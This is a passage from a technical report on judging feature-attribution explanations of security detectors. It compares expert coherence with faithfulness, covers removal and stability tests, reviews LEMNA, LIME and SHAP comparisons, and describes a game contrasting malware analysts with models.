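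To find out whether the detector learned a shortcut, the maintainer needs malware without the artefact and harmless files with it. *DORA* (2022), a study of unusual representations in neural networks, notes that models with shortcuts perform poorly on sub-groups where the correlation is absent. If all the signed malware in training came from one archive, the detector should fail on unsigned malware from another. It would miss a keylogger that contacts a new domain but lacks the artefact (score −0.2) and would flag a harmless program that has it (score 1.0).

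An explanation of a single input isn't enough to establish that a detector relies on a shortcut. *ExSum* (2022), a framework for turning explanations of single inputs into general statements about a model, gives the example of chest X-rays in which most COVID-19 images carry one hospital's watermark. A high score for the watermark in one image raises the suspicion that the model relies on watermarks, but that claim covers all images that have one. Attributions can also fail to raise the suspicion, a risk named in the title of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Shortcuts are a concern in security too, and *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) looks for them in detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs.

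A list of scores doesn't show whether an unexpected feature is spurious or a real sign that the expert didn't know. *ExSum* describes a model that predicts cancer from early scans more accurately than doctors do. If its labels come from follow-up visits, it probably uses cues that doctors miss, and an explanation that matched the doctors' knowledge would hide them. `author_dot`, the unexpected SHAP feature that interested the PDF expert, may be a similar case in security, but Bhusal and colleagues report no test of whether it indicates malware.

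Shortcuts and real signs can't always be clearly separated, and attackers can change which features are which. Suppose the signing artefact comes from a stolen certificate that one criminal group uses for all its programs. The artefact would then be good evidence of who made the file, and an analyst would want to know about it. But it would still not be part of what the program does, and the group could switch certificates without changing its code. New data can show that the artefact has worked so far, but whether it will keep working depends on how hard it would be for attackers to drop it. This is why the table requires a reason as well as continued accuracy.

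Unreadable features are the least worrying cause of disagreement, because neither the detector nor the explanation method has to change. If the detector relied on the keylogging call but the list showed it as column 8,812, an expert might object to a feature they would have marked themselves. This can be tested by rewriting the list in readable terms and showing it to the expert again, with the scores unchanged. If the rewritten list also adds facts about the file, the expert may approve of those facts instead of the attribution.

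### When low coherence is evidence of unfaithfulness

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, distinguish whether a model works in a way people find plausible from whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A faithful explanation agrees with people if the model is plausible and disagrees if it isn't. An unfaithful explanation disagrees with people if the model is plausible, but could agree or disagree if the model is implausible. Low agreement can therefore come from an unfaithful explanation of a plausible model or a faithful explanation of an implausible one.

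How strongly a low score suggests that an explanation is unfaithful depends on how often the detector relies on evidence that experts would expect. Suppose that 80% of a tool's explanations are faithful, and that an unfaithful explanation matches the expert half the time when the verdict rests on evidence experts would not expect. If 90% of verdicts rest on expected evidence, a mismatch raises the probability that the explanation is unfaithful from 20% to 70%. If only 10% do, a mismatch lowers it to 13%. It is therefore reasonable to treat poor coherence as a sign of unfaithfulness for detectors that mostly use the evidence experts would. But people usually want the explanation in order to find out whether the detector does this.

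Wang and Wang give an extreme example of a strange model. They took an image classifier with random, untrained weights, which labelled 0.102% of ordinary photographs correctly. Altering the photographs imperceptibly to suit the network raised its accuracy to 99.956%. Heat maps of a trained version highlighted the objects in the pictures, while the untrained version's heat maps looked much less sensible. A network with random weights has no reason to rely on objects, so a reviewer who blamed the heat-map method could be wrong.

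Wang and Wang's other example resembles the signing artefact but is less convincing. They built a linear classifier for handwritten digits, in which each pixel's exact contribution to a score is its weight times its value. They then raised the top-left pixel's weight so that it contributed most to every digit's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images whose top-ranked pixel lay inside a box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%. Wang and Wang blame this mismatch on the model and say that explanations ought to reveal it. However, the change raised all ten digits' scores equally, so it couldn't affect which digit won. An expert would therefore be right to dismiss the pixel as irrelevant to the decision, even though it contributed most to the scores.

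### Explanations that satisfy experts but misreport the detector

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built an explanation that experts would like for a classifier that used race and gender to help with bail decisions. The explanation was a set of if-then rules designed to imitate the classifier's outputs while leaving out race and gender and favouring features that experts expected, such as earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the classifier itself.

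Checking that the rules give the same outputs as the classifier doesn't solve this problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as the rate at which the two agree, and they prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. This happens when permitted features carry the same information as the prohibited ones. In the worked example, suppose that all files with the signing artefact, and no others, have the keylogging call. The rule "malicious if b" would then match the detector on every file, and an expert would approve of it. But the rule would not match the detector on a new keylogger without the artefact. This kind of fidelity is weaker than faithfulness as this report defines it, and detecting the difference requires files that have only one of a and b.

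A mismatch between an explanation and expert knowledge prompts questions, as it did for both experts whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed, but a match gives nobody a reason to run further tests. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to be the model's reasoning. An analyst who closes an alert because the explanation "makes sense" is in a similar position.

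### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The usability version of the claim is easier to test with people, because researchers can check whether they correctly predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

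In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students, who gave 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The model had misclassified half the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

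LIME improved students' predictions by 11.25 percentage points on the income data, where they averaged about 71% without explanations, but by only 1 point on the reviews. None of the other four methods produced a clear improvement in either domain when the two tests were combined. LIME's result is fairly weak evidence because it was the only clear improvement (p = 0.014) in ten comparisons. A method the researchers based on similar examples improved predictions by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests.

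The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in their accuracy at predicting the model for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. A higher rating was therefore not a reliable sign that a student could predict the model. These ratings measure how informative an explanation seemed, which isn't quite the same as coherence, and the students weren't security analysts. But an expert who likes an attribution could also wrongly assume that they can predict the model.

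An experienced analyst can often predict an accurate detector's output by judging the file and ignoring the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which used language models in place of people. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the class names matched a classifier's outputs more than 70% of the time. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so the language models must also have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations added only small gains for three of the four language models and made the fourth worse. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, which for the worked example means including unsigned keyloggers and harmless signed programs.

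*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays the view that predictability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model rather than any possible program. On this view, if a reader can use an explanation to predict the detector's output, that is evidence that the explanation carries information about the detector. A failure to predict is harder to interpret, because another reader might have succeeded with the same explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly distinguishes the value an explanation could have if people used its information well from the improvement in accuracy they actually achieve.

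### Measuring coherence

Li and Gadyatskaya divide evaluations of coherence into case studies, user studies and comparisons with human annotations. They argue that many case studies and user studies test whether people understand an explanation but don't measure how well, whereas annotations allow a numerical comparison. For malware, they knew of only one method that makes such a comparison, XMal, which checks written explanations against known facts about malware families. They also mention that some researchers call coherence "correctness". This is confusing because *ExSum* uses the same word for faithfulness.

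The usual measures compare two sets. Let E be the features that the expert marked and T the features that the attribution ranks highest:

intersection over union = |T ∩ E| / |T ∪ E|

precision = |T ∩ E| / |T|

recall = |T ∩ E| / |E|

Precision is the share of listed features that the expert marked, and recall is the share of marked features that are listed. F1 is their harmonic mean. In the worked example, features a and b have the highest attributions, and the expert marked b and c. The two sets share one feature out of three, so intersection over union is one third, and precision and recall are both one half.

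These numbers depend on how many features count as "highest". Because of the mismatch that Li and Gadyatskaya describe between continuous scores and yes-or-no marks, someone has to choose a cut-off. Three cut-offs give three different impressions of the same attribution:

| Smallest score that counts | Features listed | Intersection over union | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
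| 1.0 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | a, b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | a, b, c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Intersection over union also ignores the order of features, which is a problem for long lists. Any top-ten list with all three image positions scores 0.3, whether they come first or last, but the PDF expert chose methods by their top feature.

Measures based on the order of features don't need a cut-off. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of networks that process graphs, uses F1 for yes-or-no explanations and the area under the precision-recall curve for continuous ones. A common way to estimate that area is average precision, which averages the precision at each marked feature going down the list. If the order is a, b, c and only b and c are marked, precision is 1/2 at b and 2/3 at c, so the average is 0.58. This is the lowest possible value when two of three features are marked, and a random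 order would average 0.81. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0 for the same list, because both marked features rank below the unmarked one. Published scores therefore need to be compared with the score expected from a random order.

If the expert ranks the features instead of marking them, Spearman's rank correlation can compare the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. If the expert ranks b first, c second and a third, the differences are 2, 1 and 1, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Ranking requires more of experts than marking does, and they may have no opinion about which feature of a PDF should be 80th and which 81st.

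These calculations don't determine whose marks to use. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that plausibility depends on the judge's expertise, and that comparing an explanation with one reference ignores other valid explanations. One malware analyst might mark the keylogging call and another the network contact, and a detector could reasonably use either. A more fundamental problem is that experts mark evidence that a file is malicious, while attributions list what moved the detector's score. For this reason, *BAGEL* objects to calling agreement with human marks "accuracy". These measures are still common, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists F1, AUC, area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union as ways to score explanations against highlighted text.

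High agreement also doesn't guarantee that people will find an explanation useful. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to decide whether an image classifier's label was right. For two heat-map methods, they compared users' accuracy with the overlap between the heat map and a human-drawn box around the object. Even with the best cut-off for each method, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was at most 0.22 and close to zero in most cases. This analysis used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether overlap matters when users need to catch a mistake.

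Nguyen and colleagues also tested heat maps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. On the main image collection, people with these maps were right 72.06% of the time, compared with 72.58% for people with Grad-CAM, a well-known method that uses the classifier. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A map that picks out the right object can evidently look and work much like an explanation without containing any information about the classifier.

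### Coherence as a requirement and as a target

The argument for requiring coherence is that it helps users. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, says explanations should agree with human expectations because this makes them easier to accept and interpret. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) concludes that fidelity to the algorithm is the wrong goal for the users it studied, who never asked to understand how the algorithm works. Security analysts may feel the same way during triage, when they want to know about the file and have little time to study a neural network. But context about a file doesn't explain the detector, and analysts need to know which of the two they are reading. One expert in the same study warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in critical medical applications.

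The case against coherence concerns its use in choosing between explanation methods. A maintainer who keeps whichever method agrees best with experts will choose well if the detector is sound. For the detector with the signing artefact, that rule will favour a method that hides the artefact. Coherence is therefore least reliable when the detector is flawed, which is when a maintainer most needs the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects plausibility as a goal and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) quotes a similar warning about heat maps, whose quality depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the method.

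*ExSum* offers a compromise that fits the worked example. A correct explanation of a model with a shortcut should agree poorly with human expectations, but if two explanations are equally correct, the one that agrees better may be preferable because people will understand it more easily. Coherence can therefore help to choose wording, feature grouping or the number of items on the screen, once other tests have established that the candidates are about equally faithful. It does not justify replacing a with b and c. A maintainer who wants an explanation that experts will recognise can retrain the detector without the artefact in its inputs. If the new detector relies on the keylogging call and the new domain, a faithful attribution will list them.

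## Tests of whether attributions reflect what the detector computes

Researchers commonly test attributions without expert judges by removing features, rerunning the method, changing the input slightly, or randomising the network's weights. Each of these tests can pass a bad attribution or fail a good one. Since 2018, they have produced conflicting rankings of the same attribution methods on security detectors.

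### Removing features

Warnecke and colleagues call their version of the removal test descriptive accuracy. For an input x that the detector F assigns to class c, they calculate

DAₖ(x) = F(x with its k highest-ranked features set to 0), the new score for class c

They raise k step by step and plot the result. If the attribution has found the features that matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Kalakoti and colleagues use a variant that checks the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. They replace random sets of features, B, with baseline values and calculate

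corr( Σ aᵢ for i in B, F(x) − F(x with B replaced) )

A high correlation means that the sets with the largest total attribution also change the output most.

Redundant features can make a correct attribution fail a test that removes the top-ranked features. In the toy detector where either of two JavaScript keywords is enough for a score of 1, integrated gradients gives each keyword 0.5. Removing one keyword leaves the score at 1, so the attribution looks wrong until the test removes both (k = 2).

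A more serious problem is that removing features creates inputs unlike any the detector was trained on. The score may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because an important feature is missing. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of removal on a piece of vulnerable code. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by the plain gradient lowered the detector's score by 72.33%, and using the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88.13%. They call this "random dominance" and suspect that unfamiliar inputs cause it. In a standard image collection, a separate program for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged 10.15% of the original test images and 64.24% of those with features removed.

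For security detectors, He et al. found that removing features at random often turned malicious samples benign, whereas setting features to zero doesn't make a benign sample look malicious. The removal test is therefore too easy to pass on malicious files and nearly useless on benign ones. At a minimum, it needs a comparison with random removal.

### Rerunning the method and changing the input

To measure stability, researchers usually run a method twice on the same input and calculate the share of top-ranked features that the two lists have in common:

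overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

Two random top-ten lists drawn from 135 PDF features would overlap by 10/135 on average, or about 0.07, so a score of 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. A high score is much less informative, because a method that always printed the same ten features would score 1, and so would LIME if it ran with the same random seed each time.

Other tests change the input slightly without changing the verdict, and check whether the explanation stays the same. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, distinguishes these small changes from deliberate attacks on the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that make many gradient-based methods produce an explanation the attacker chose, while the classification stays the same. These attacks are harder to carry out on security data than on images, because a yes-or-no feature can't change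 by a tiny amount and a careless edit can break a program. A faithful explanation has to change if a small change to the input makes the detector rely on different evidence, so a method can fail this test because of the detector's behaviour.

### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of the trained network. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers reset a network's weights to their initial random values and found that some gradient-based methods still drew on patterns in the input. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compares such methods to an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in a picture without using any classifier and would score very well on stability.

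Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, so a method that gave every feature the wrong sign would pass. The test also requires access to the network, so it suits model maintainers. The two main comparisons from 2020 do not include it among their criteria.

### LEMNA and its first results

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) believed their method, *LEMNA*, was the first explanation method designed specifically for security. Like LIME, it fits a simpler model around one input, but LIME uses a single linear model, in which each feature contributes independently. This works poorly for machine code, because a byte's meaning depends on the bytes around it and the detector's score can be highly nonlinear near the input.

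LEMNA changes both assumptions. To follow bends, it combines K linear models:

y = Σ πₖ (βₖx + εₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of the k-th linear model, βₖ contains its coefficients and εₖ is random error. To handle dependent features, LEMNA adds a constraint called fused lasso to each linear model:

Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S

The sum runs over neighbouring features j and j − 1. A small S forces neighbours to have similar coefficients, so a run of bytes gets credit as a group. The method works as follows:

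1. Make and score altered copies of the input, as LIME does.
2. Assign the copies to the K linear models, refit each model to its copies, and repeat until the assignment settles.
3. Pick the linear model that best fits the detector near the input, and use its coefficients as the attribution.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a PDF malware detector that uses the usual 135 features and on a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in machine code. They set the constraint's limit, S, to 0.0001 for the code and 10,000 for the PDFs, whose features are less dependent on one another. A limit of 10,000 is so loose that the constraint probably had no effect, and the mixture of linear models was then the only real difference from LIME on PDFs.

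The simpler model that LEMNA uses to approximate the detector reproduced its scores much better than LIME's did. For PDFs, the root mean square error was 0.026 with LEMNA and 0.118 with LIME. For machine code, it was at most 0.020 with LEMNA and at least 0.153 with LIME. This doesn't prove that LEMNA's coefficients are right, since a more flexible model can match the scores more easily even if it credits the wrong features.

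Three further tests bear more directly on the features:

- Removing the top five of 200 bytes left at most 25% of inputs with their original label.
- Copying a PDF's top five features into a file of the opposite class changed that file's label in 75% of cases.
- Keeping only the top five features and randomising the rest preserved the original label in 85–90% of cases.

LIME did worse on all three, and on PDFs it was no better than picking features at random. But the full comparison included only LIME and random selection as baselines. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that SHAP was slower and less accurate than LIME, and they tested no gradient method.

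They also used LEMNA to repair the detectors. For each error, they randomized the values of the features that LEMNA identified as responsible and added the altered samples to the training data. Among 3,000 test PDFs, missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. This suggests that LEMNA's feature lists were useful to a maintainer, though a comparison with randomly chosen features would be needed to show how much of the improvement was due to LEMNA.

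### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the detector's output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the nodes so that the total stays the same. They compared the methods on the PDF detector, two Android malware detectors, one using app properties such as permissions and the other using raw instructions, and VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that finds vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

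Four of the six criteria give numbers, and the table shows their averages over the detectors. Sparsity measures how many features have scores near zero, so higher values mean fewer features to inspect.

| Method | Area under removal curve (lower is better) | Sparsity | Overlap between reruns | Seconds per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
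| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

LEMNA came fifth in the removal test and last in sparsity and speed. LIME beat it in the removal test on all four detectors, including VulDeePecker, the kind of sequence model Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA for. LIME scored 0.571 there and LEMNA 0.764, where lower is better. On PDFs, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance, LIME scored 0.257 and LEMNA 0.405. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with three linear models instead of six, which might explain part of the reversal, although Guo and colleagues had reported that such settings made little difference. At least one of the two results depends on details of the implementation or the test.

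The averages also hide large differences between detectors. On raw Android instructions, only integrated gradients and LRP found features whose removal had much effect (0.499 and 0.504, against 0.858 or more for the others). On VulDeePecker, LIME did as well as integrated gradients. The test may also favour integrated gradients, because it removes features by setting them to zero, the usual baseline for that method.

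The other two criteria are completeness and robustness. A method is complete if it produces a usable explanation for every input, which differs from the property of the same name in integrated gradients. To explain an input, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need the detector to give the opposite verdict on some altered copies of it, and about 5% of the copies can be enough. Only 31% of benign apps in one Android dataset reached that level. For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros, which would not tell an analyst why the detector had cleared it. Warnecke and colleagues relied on published attacks to assess robustness and rated all six methods as weak.

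They also measured how much the methods agreed. On VulDeePecker, every method produced a different top-ten list. In one program with a buffer overflow (writing more data than the reserved memory can hold), integrated gradients highlighted a call to `wmemset`. LIME highlighted `memmove` instead and scored `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability.

### Five methods on Android malware

Working in parallel with Warnecke's group, Fan and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA with two methods that produce rules, Anchor and LORE. Anchor looks for conditions under which the verdict nearly always stays the same, whatever the other features are. LORE generates similar inputs, trains a small decision tree on them and reads a rule off the tree. The detectors used 295 app features, including permissions and function calls, to separate malware from benign apps or to assign malware to families.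 Most of the experiments used random forests, which combine many decision trees, so they are weaker evidence about deep networks.

The five methods' explanations of the same app had an average similarity below 0.3. For one malicious app, LIME scored the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP scored it as evidence against.

Their definition of stability differs from Warnecke's. They trained nearly identical random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and measured how similar a method's explanations were across them. LIME and SHAP scored around 0.85. Anchor, LORE and LEMNA all scored below 0.6, and LEMNA was the least stable, averaging below 0.4.

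LIME and SHAP did surprisingly well, given that comparing different models should add to the variation between reruns that Warnecke and colleagues measured at 0.353 and 0.279. The type of detector probably explains much of the gap. Fan and colleagues found both methods much less stable on a neural network than on a support vector machine, a simpler classifier.

Low stability across models isn't necessarily caused by the explanation method. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks to imitate their PDF detector's outputs, then explained the substitutes with LRP, which has no random component. The substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the original's by only about 0.55. Networks can evidently produce similar outputs while relying on partly different features.

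Fan and colleagues define robustness as

average similarity to explanations of apps with the same label − average similarity to explanations of apps with other labels

On one dataset with 36 malware families, LIME scored 0.611 (0.840 − 0.229), SHAP 0.354, Anchor 0.271, LORE 0.154 and LEMNA 0.144. The measure assumes that a detector recognises all members of a family by the same signs. If the detector uses different signs for different members, a faithful method will score lower for reporting them.

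Effectiveness is a removal test that measures the share of apps whose label changes when the researchers flip the values of the top k features. LIME did best, and flipping enough of its top features changed nearly every label. For malware detection, LORE came second, followed by Anchor and SHAP, which were close together. LEMNA came last on all three measures, and the order of the methods was nearly the same on three other types of classifier. The study included no gradient methods, so it doesn't show whether LIME would outperform them.

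### LIME and SHAP on one network flow

A tutorial by Nadeem and colleagues shows how easily a reader can misinterpret attribution scores, even when the method is not at fault. They trained a detector to recognise traffic from infected machines, using 12 features of each network flow (a summary of one exchange between two computers), and then explained 140 of its verdicts. The detector was an ensemble of decision trees, not a deep network.

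LIME gave very small weights to all features for almost every flow. Nadeem and colleagues say this means that LIME has low confidence, given the flow's surroundings, but an analyst might conclude that no feature matters much and that similar flows would get the same verdict. The weights are the slopes of LIME's linear model. Slopes near zero can mean that the score hardly changes nearby, or that it rises and falls in a way no linear model can follow. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know how well the model fits, which the weights don't show. In SHAP, by contrast, tiny values for every feature would mean that the flow's score is close to average.

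One of the 140 flows was a false alarm, for which the two methods gave these values:

| Feature of the flow | SHAP value | LIME weight (size only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection state, code 54 | 0.234 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent by the source, 186 | −0.176 | 0.00 |
| Start time | −0.121 | 0.14 |
| Destination port, 80 | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| Source port, 1703 | −0.111 | 0.17 |

SHAP ranks the connection state first, while LIME almost ignores it. Nadeem and colleagues found that connection state 54 and 186 source bytes occurred almost only in malicious training flows, and concluded that these two values had caused the false alarm. However, the SHAP value for the source bytes is negative, which counts against "malicious", so only the connection state fits their explanation.

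LIME and SHAP disagreed on the top three features at a rate of 25.5% over all 140 flows. However, both methods can also pick the same shortcut. Both ranked the start time among the three most important features of the false alarm, although when a flow was recorded does not indicate whether it is malicious. The detector did use the start time. When the researchers moved the start time of a benign flow back by four weeks, the detector's rating changed from 65% likely to be malicious to 94% likely to be benign. Retraining without the start time and the source port lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 86.4% to 74.4%.

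### Newer tests and the early rankings

He and colleagues designed their "trend tests" to avoid inputs with missing features. The main one plants evidence whose importance they can control:

1. Continue training a detector on data in which some malicious files carry a trigger (a fixed pattern of features) and the label "benign".
2. Save the detector at intervals as it learns to obey the trigger.
3. Explain a file containing the trigger with each saved version, and record how much of the trigger appears among the top-ranked features.
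4. Correlate that share with the probability that each version assigns to the planted label.

The second test inserts growing portions of the trigger into a file. The third test uses no trigger and starts from random weights. It checks whether explanations change most when training changes the network most, so it is a gradual version of the weight-randomisation test.

For the PDF detector, the plain gradient did best, with an average correlation of 0.66 over the three tests. A variant of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input scored 0.63. Ordinary integrated gradients did poorly, although it had come first on the same kind of detector in Warnecke's removal test. It was the best method for vulnerability detection, but its score of 0.45 is still below "moderate" on He and colleagues' scale. These tests also have limits, since a method that finds a planted trigger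 may still miss weaker evidence spread over many features.

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on five security tasks in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, the newest broad comparison. One of the methods was their own XSEC, a detector that produces an explanation with each verdict. They ran each method with two random seeds and compared the top-ten lists. The table adds the overlap expected between random lists.

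| Task | Random lists | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDF malware (135 features) | 0.07 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 |
| Windows malware (100) | 0.10 | 0.192 | 0.229 | not applicable |
| Network intrusion (39) | 0.26 | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 |
| Phishing websites (38) | 0.26 | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 |

The gradient methods and occlusion scored 1.0 throughout. On PDFs, LIME was barely more consistent than chance. The early finding that methods based on random sampling are unstable still holds, but their ranking has changed. LEMNA was the least stable of the three on PDFs in 2020 and is the most stable here. It also went from producing the least sparse lists on average to producing the sparsest on PDFs.

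No method has been established as the most faithful either. Occlusion, one of the oldest methods, did best when Shreekumar and colleagues randomised the top-ranked features. XSEC did better than LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient in their tests, but its explanations describe its own network, so the comparison reflects differences between detectors as well as between explanations.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) acknowledges that faithfulness scores also depend on the replacement values. The study replaces top-ranked features with average values and compares standard attribution methods with protocol-aware versions. For LIME, the correlation between attribution and score change switched sign in five of 12 model-dataset combinations, including every one with a deep network.

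*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) found that SHAP's explanations varied more between examples of the same attack than did those of VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method. *UNAD+* (2026) calls LIME's explanations of network attacks "broadly consistent" after repeated inspection of representative cases. Given the measured overlaps, an impression from selected cases is weak evidence of stability.

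### When two methods disagree about one alert

Disagreement between two attributions doesn't show that the detector's verdict is wrong, or even that one of the attributions is unfaithful, because the methods may measure different things. In the toy detector with two interchangeable keywords, occlusion and integrated gradients give different scores, and each is correct by its own definition. Different baselines can likewise produce opposite signs.

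When explanation methods disagree, the analyst or the tool should first rerun any method that uses random sampling. If two LIME runs differ from each other as much as LIME differs from SHAP, the disagreement may be sampling noise. It also helps to check which baseline each method uses and how well LIME's linear model fits.

If the methods still disagree about a feature, the best test is to change that feature to another realistic value and run the detector again, as Nadeem and colleagues did with the start time. A large change in the score shows that the detector is sensitive to that feature in this input. No change is less conclusive, because a related feature may have kept the score the same, so the next step is to change related features together. Neither these tests nor agreement between the methods would show whether the feature is a sign of malice.

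An analyst who can't run such checks should treat both lists as suggestions for where to look in the file, and use other evidence to decide about the alert. Choosing whichever list seems more sensible would bring back the problem of judging faithfulness by coherence. Repeated disagreement about the same feature is worth reporting to the model maintainer, who can test that feature on many files.

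## Comparisons of the evidence used by detectors and by experts

Computational tests compare an attribution with the detector. Comparing an attribution with expert practice requires a record of the evidence experts actually use, and interviews provide only the experts' own accounts. One way to get a better record is to make experts give something up for each piece of evidence they see, and record which pieces they choose.

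### A game in which players pay for evidence

For *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues built an online game in which players had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine benign. Players worked from reports on each program's contents and its behaviour in an isolated test environment. Each report started blank, and players could add any of 15 sets of features, such as the program's network traffic, the functions it imports or its digital signature.

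Each file was worth 20 points, minus one for each non-empty feature set the player requested, and a wrong answer scored zero. The final score was the total points multiplied by the number of correct answers, so the maximum was 19 × 20 × 20 = 7,600. A player who requested four non-empty sets for every file and classified 16 files correctly would score 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, close to the experts' average of 4,103.

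Of the 38 experts, 27 worked in industry, and 13 had three years of experience or less. The 72 novices were students with some training in malware analysis. On average, experts classified 16.1 files correctly and took 29 minutes, while novices classified 13.7 correctly and took 44 minutes. But both groups consulted about four sets of evidence per file, and both chose the same five most often: network traffic, antivirus labels, processes, file system changes, and the signature.

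Experts and novices differed more in how they read the evidence than in which evidence they chose. The researchers added five false antivirus detections to the report on a harmless disk-usage viewer. Among players who looked at the antivirus labels, 23 of 28 experts still classified the viewer correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did. Two players, or a player and a model, can therefore use the same features and reach different verdicts.

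### What the models relied on

Aonzo and colleagues trained two models on 21,944 reports, half of them on malware. The models were a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns in neighbouring parts of its input. The researchers withheld the antivirus labels and each file's submission history from the models because they had used this information to select and label the training files. That left 13 feature sets. Both models had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. In the game, the random forest classified 17 files correctly and the CNN 16, about as many as the average expert, but the models were given all 13 sets for every file.

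The researchers ranked the feature sets for the experts by how often experts bought each set, and for the models by SHAP values. Static sets describe the file itself, and dynamic sets describe its behaviour when it runs.

| Feature set | Type | Experts | Random forest | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network traffic | dynamic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes | dynamic | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| File system | dynamic | 3 | 12 | 8 |
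| Signature | static | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Registry | dynamic | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Services | dynamic | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Imports | static | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Strings | static | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Header | static | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate) | dynamic | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Libraries loaded at run time | dynamic | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Sections | static | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources | static | 13 | 1 | 1 |

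The random forest and the CNN agree fairly well with each other, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation with the experts is −0.35 for the random forest and −0.42 for the CNN, but with only 13 items, neither value can be distinguished from no correlation.

The largest disagreement concerns the resource section, where a program stores its icons, menus and dialogue boxes. It ranked first for both models and last for the experts. Aonzo and colleagues inspected the reports and found that malware tends to hide other programs or large blocks of raw data there. One of the malicious files in the game did this, yet 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had never opened its resources. In their conference slides, Aonzo and colleagues advise analysts always to look at the resource section.

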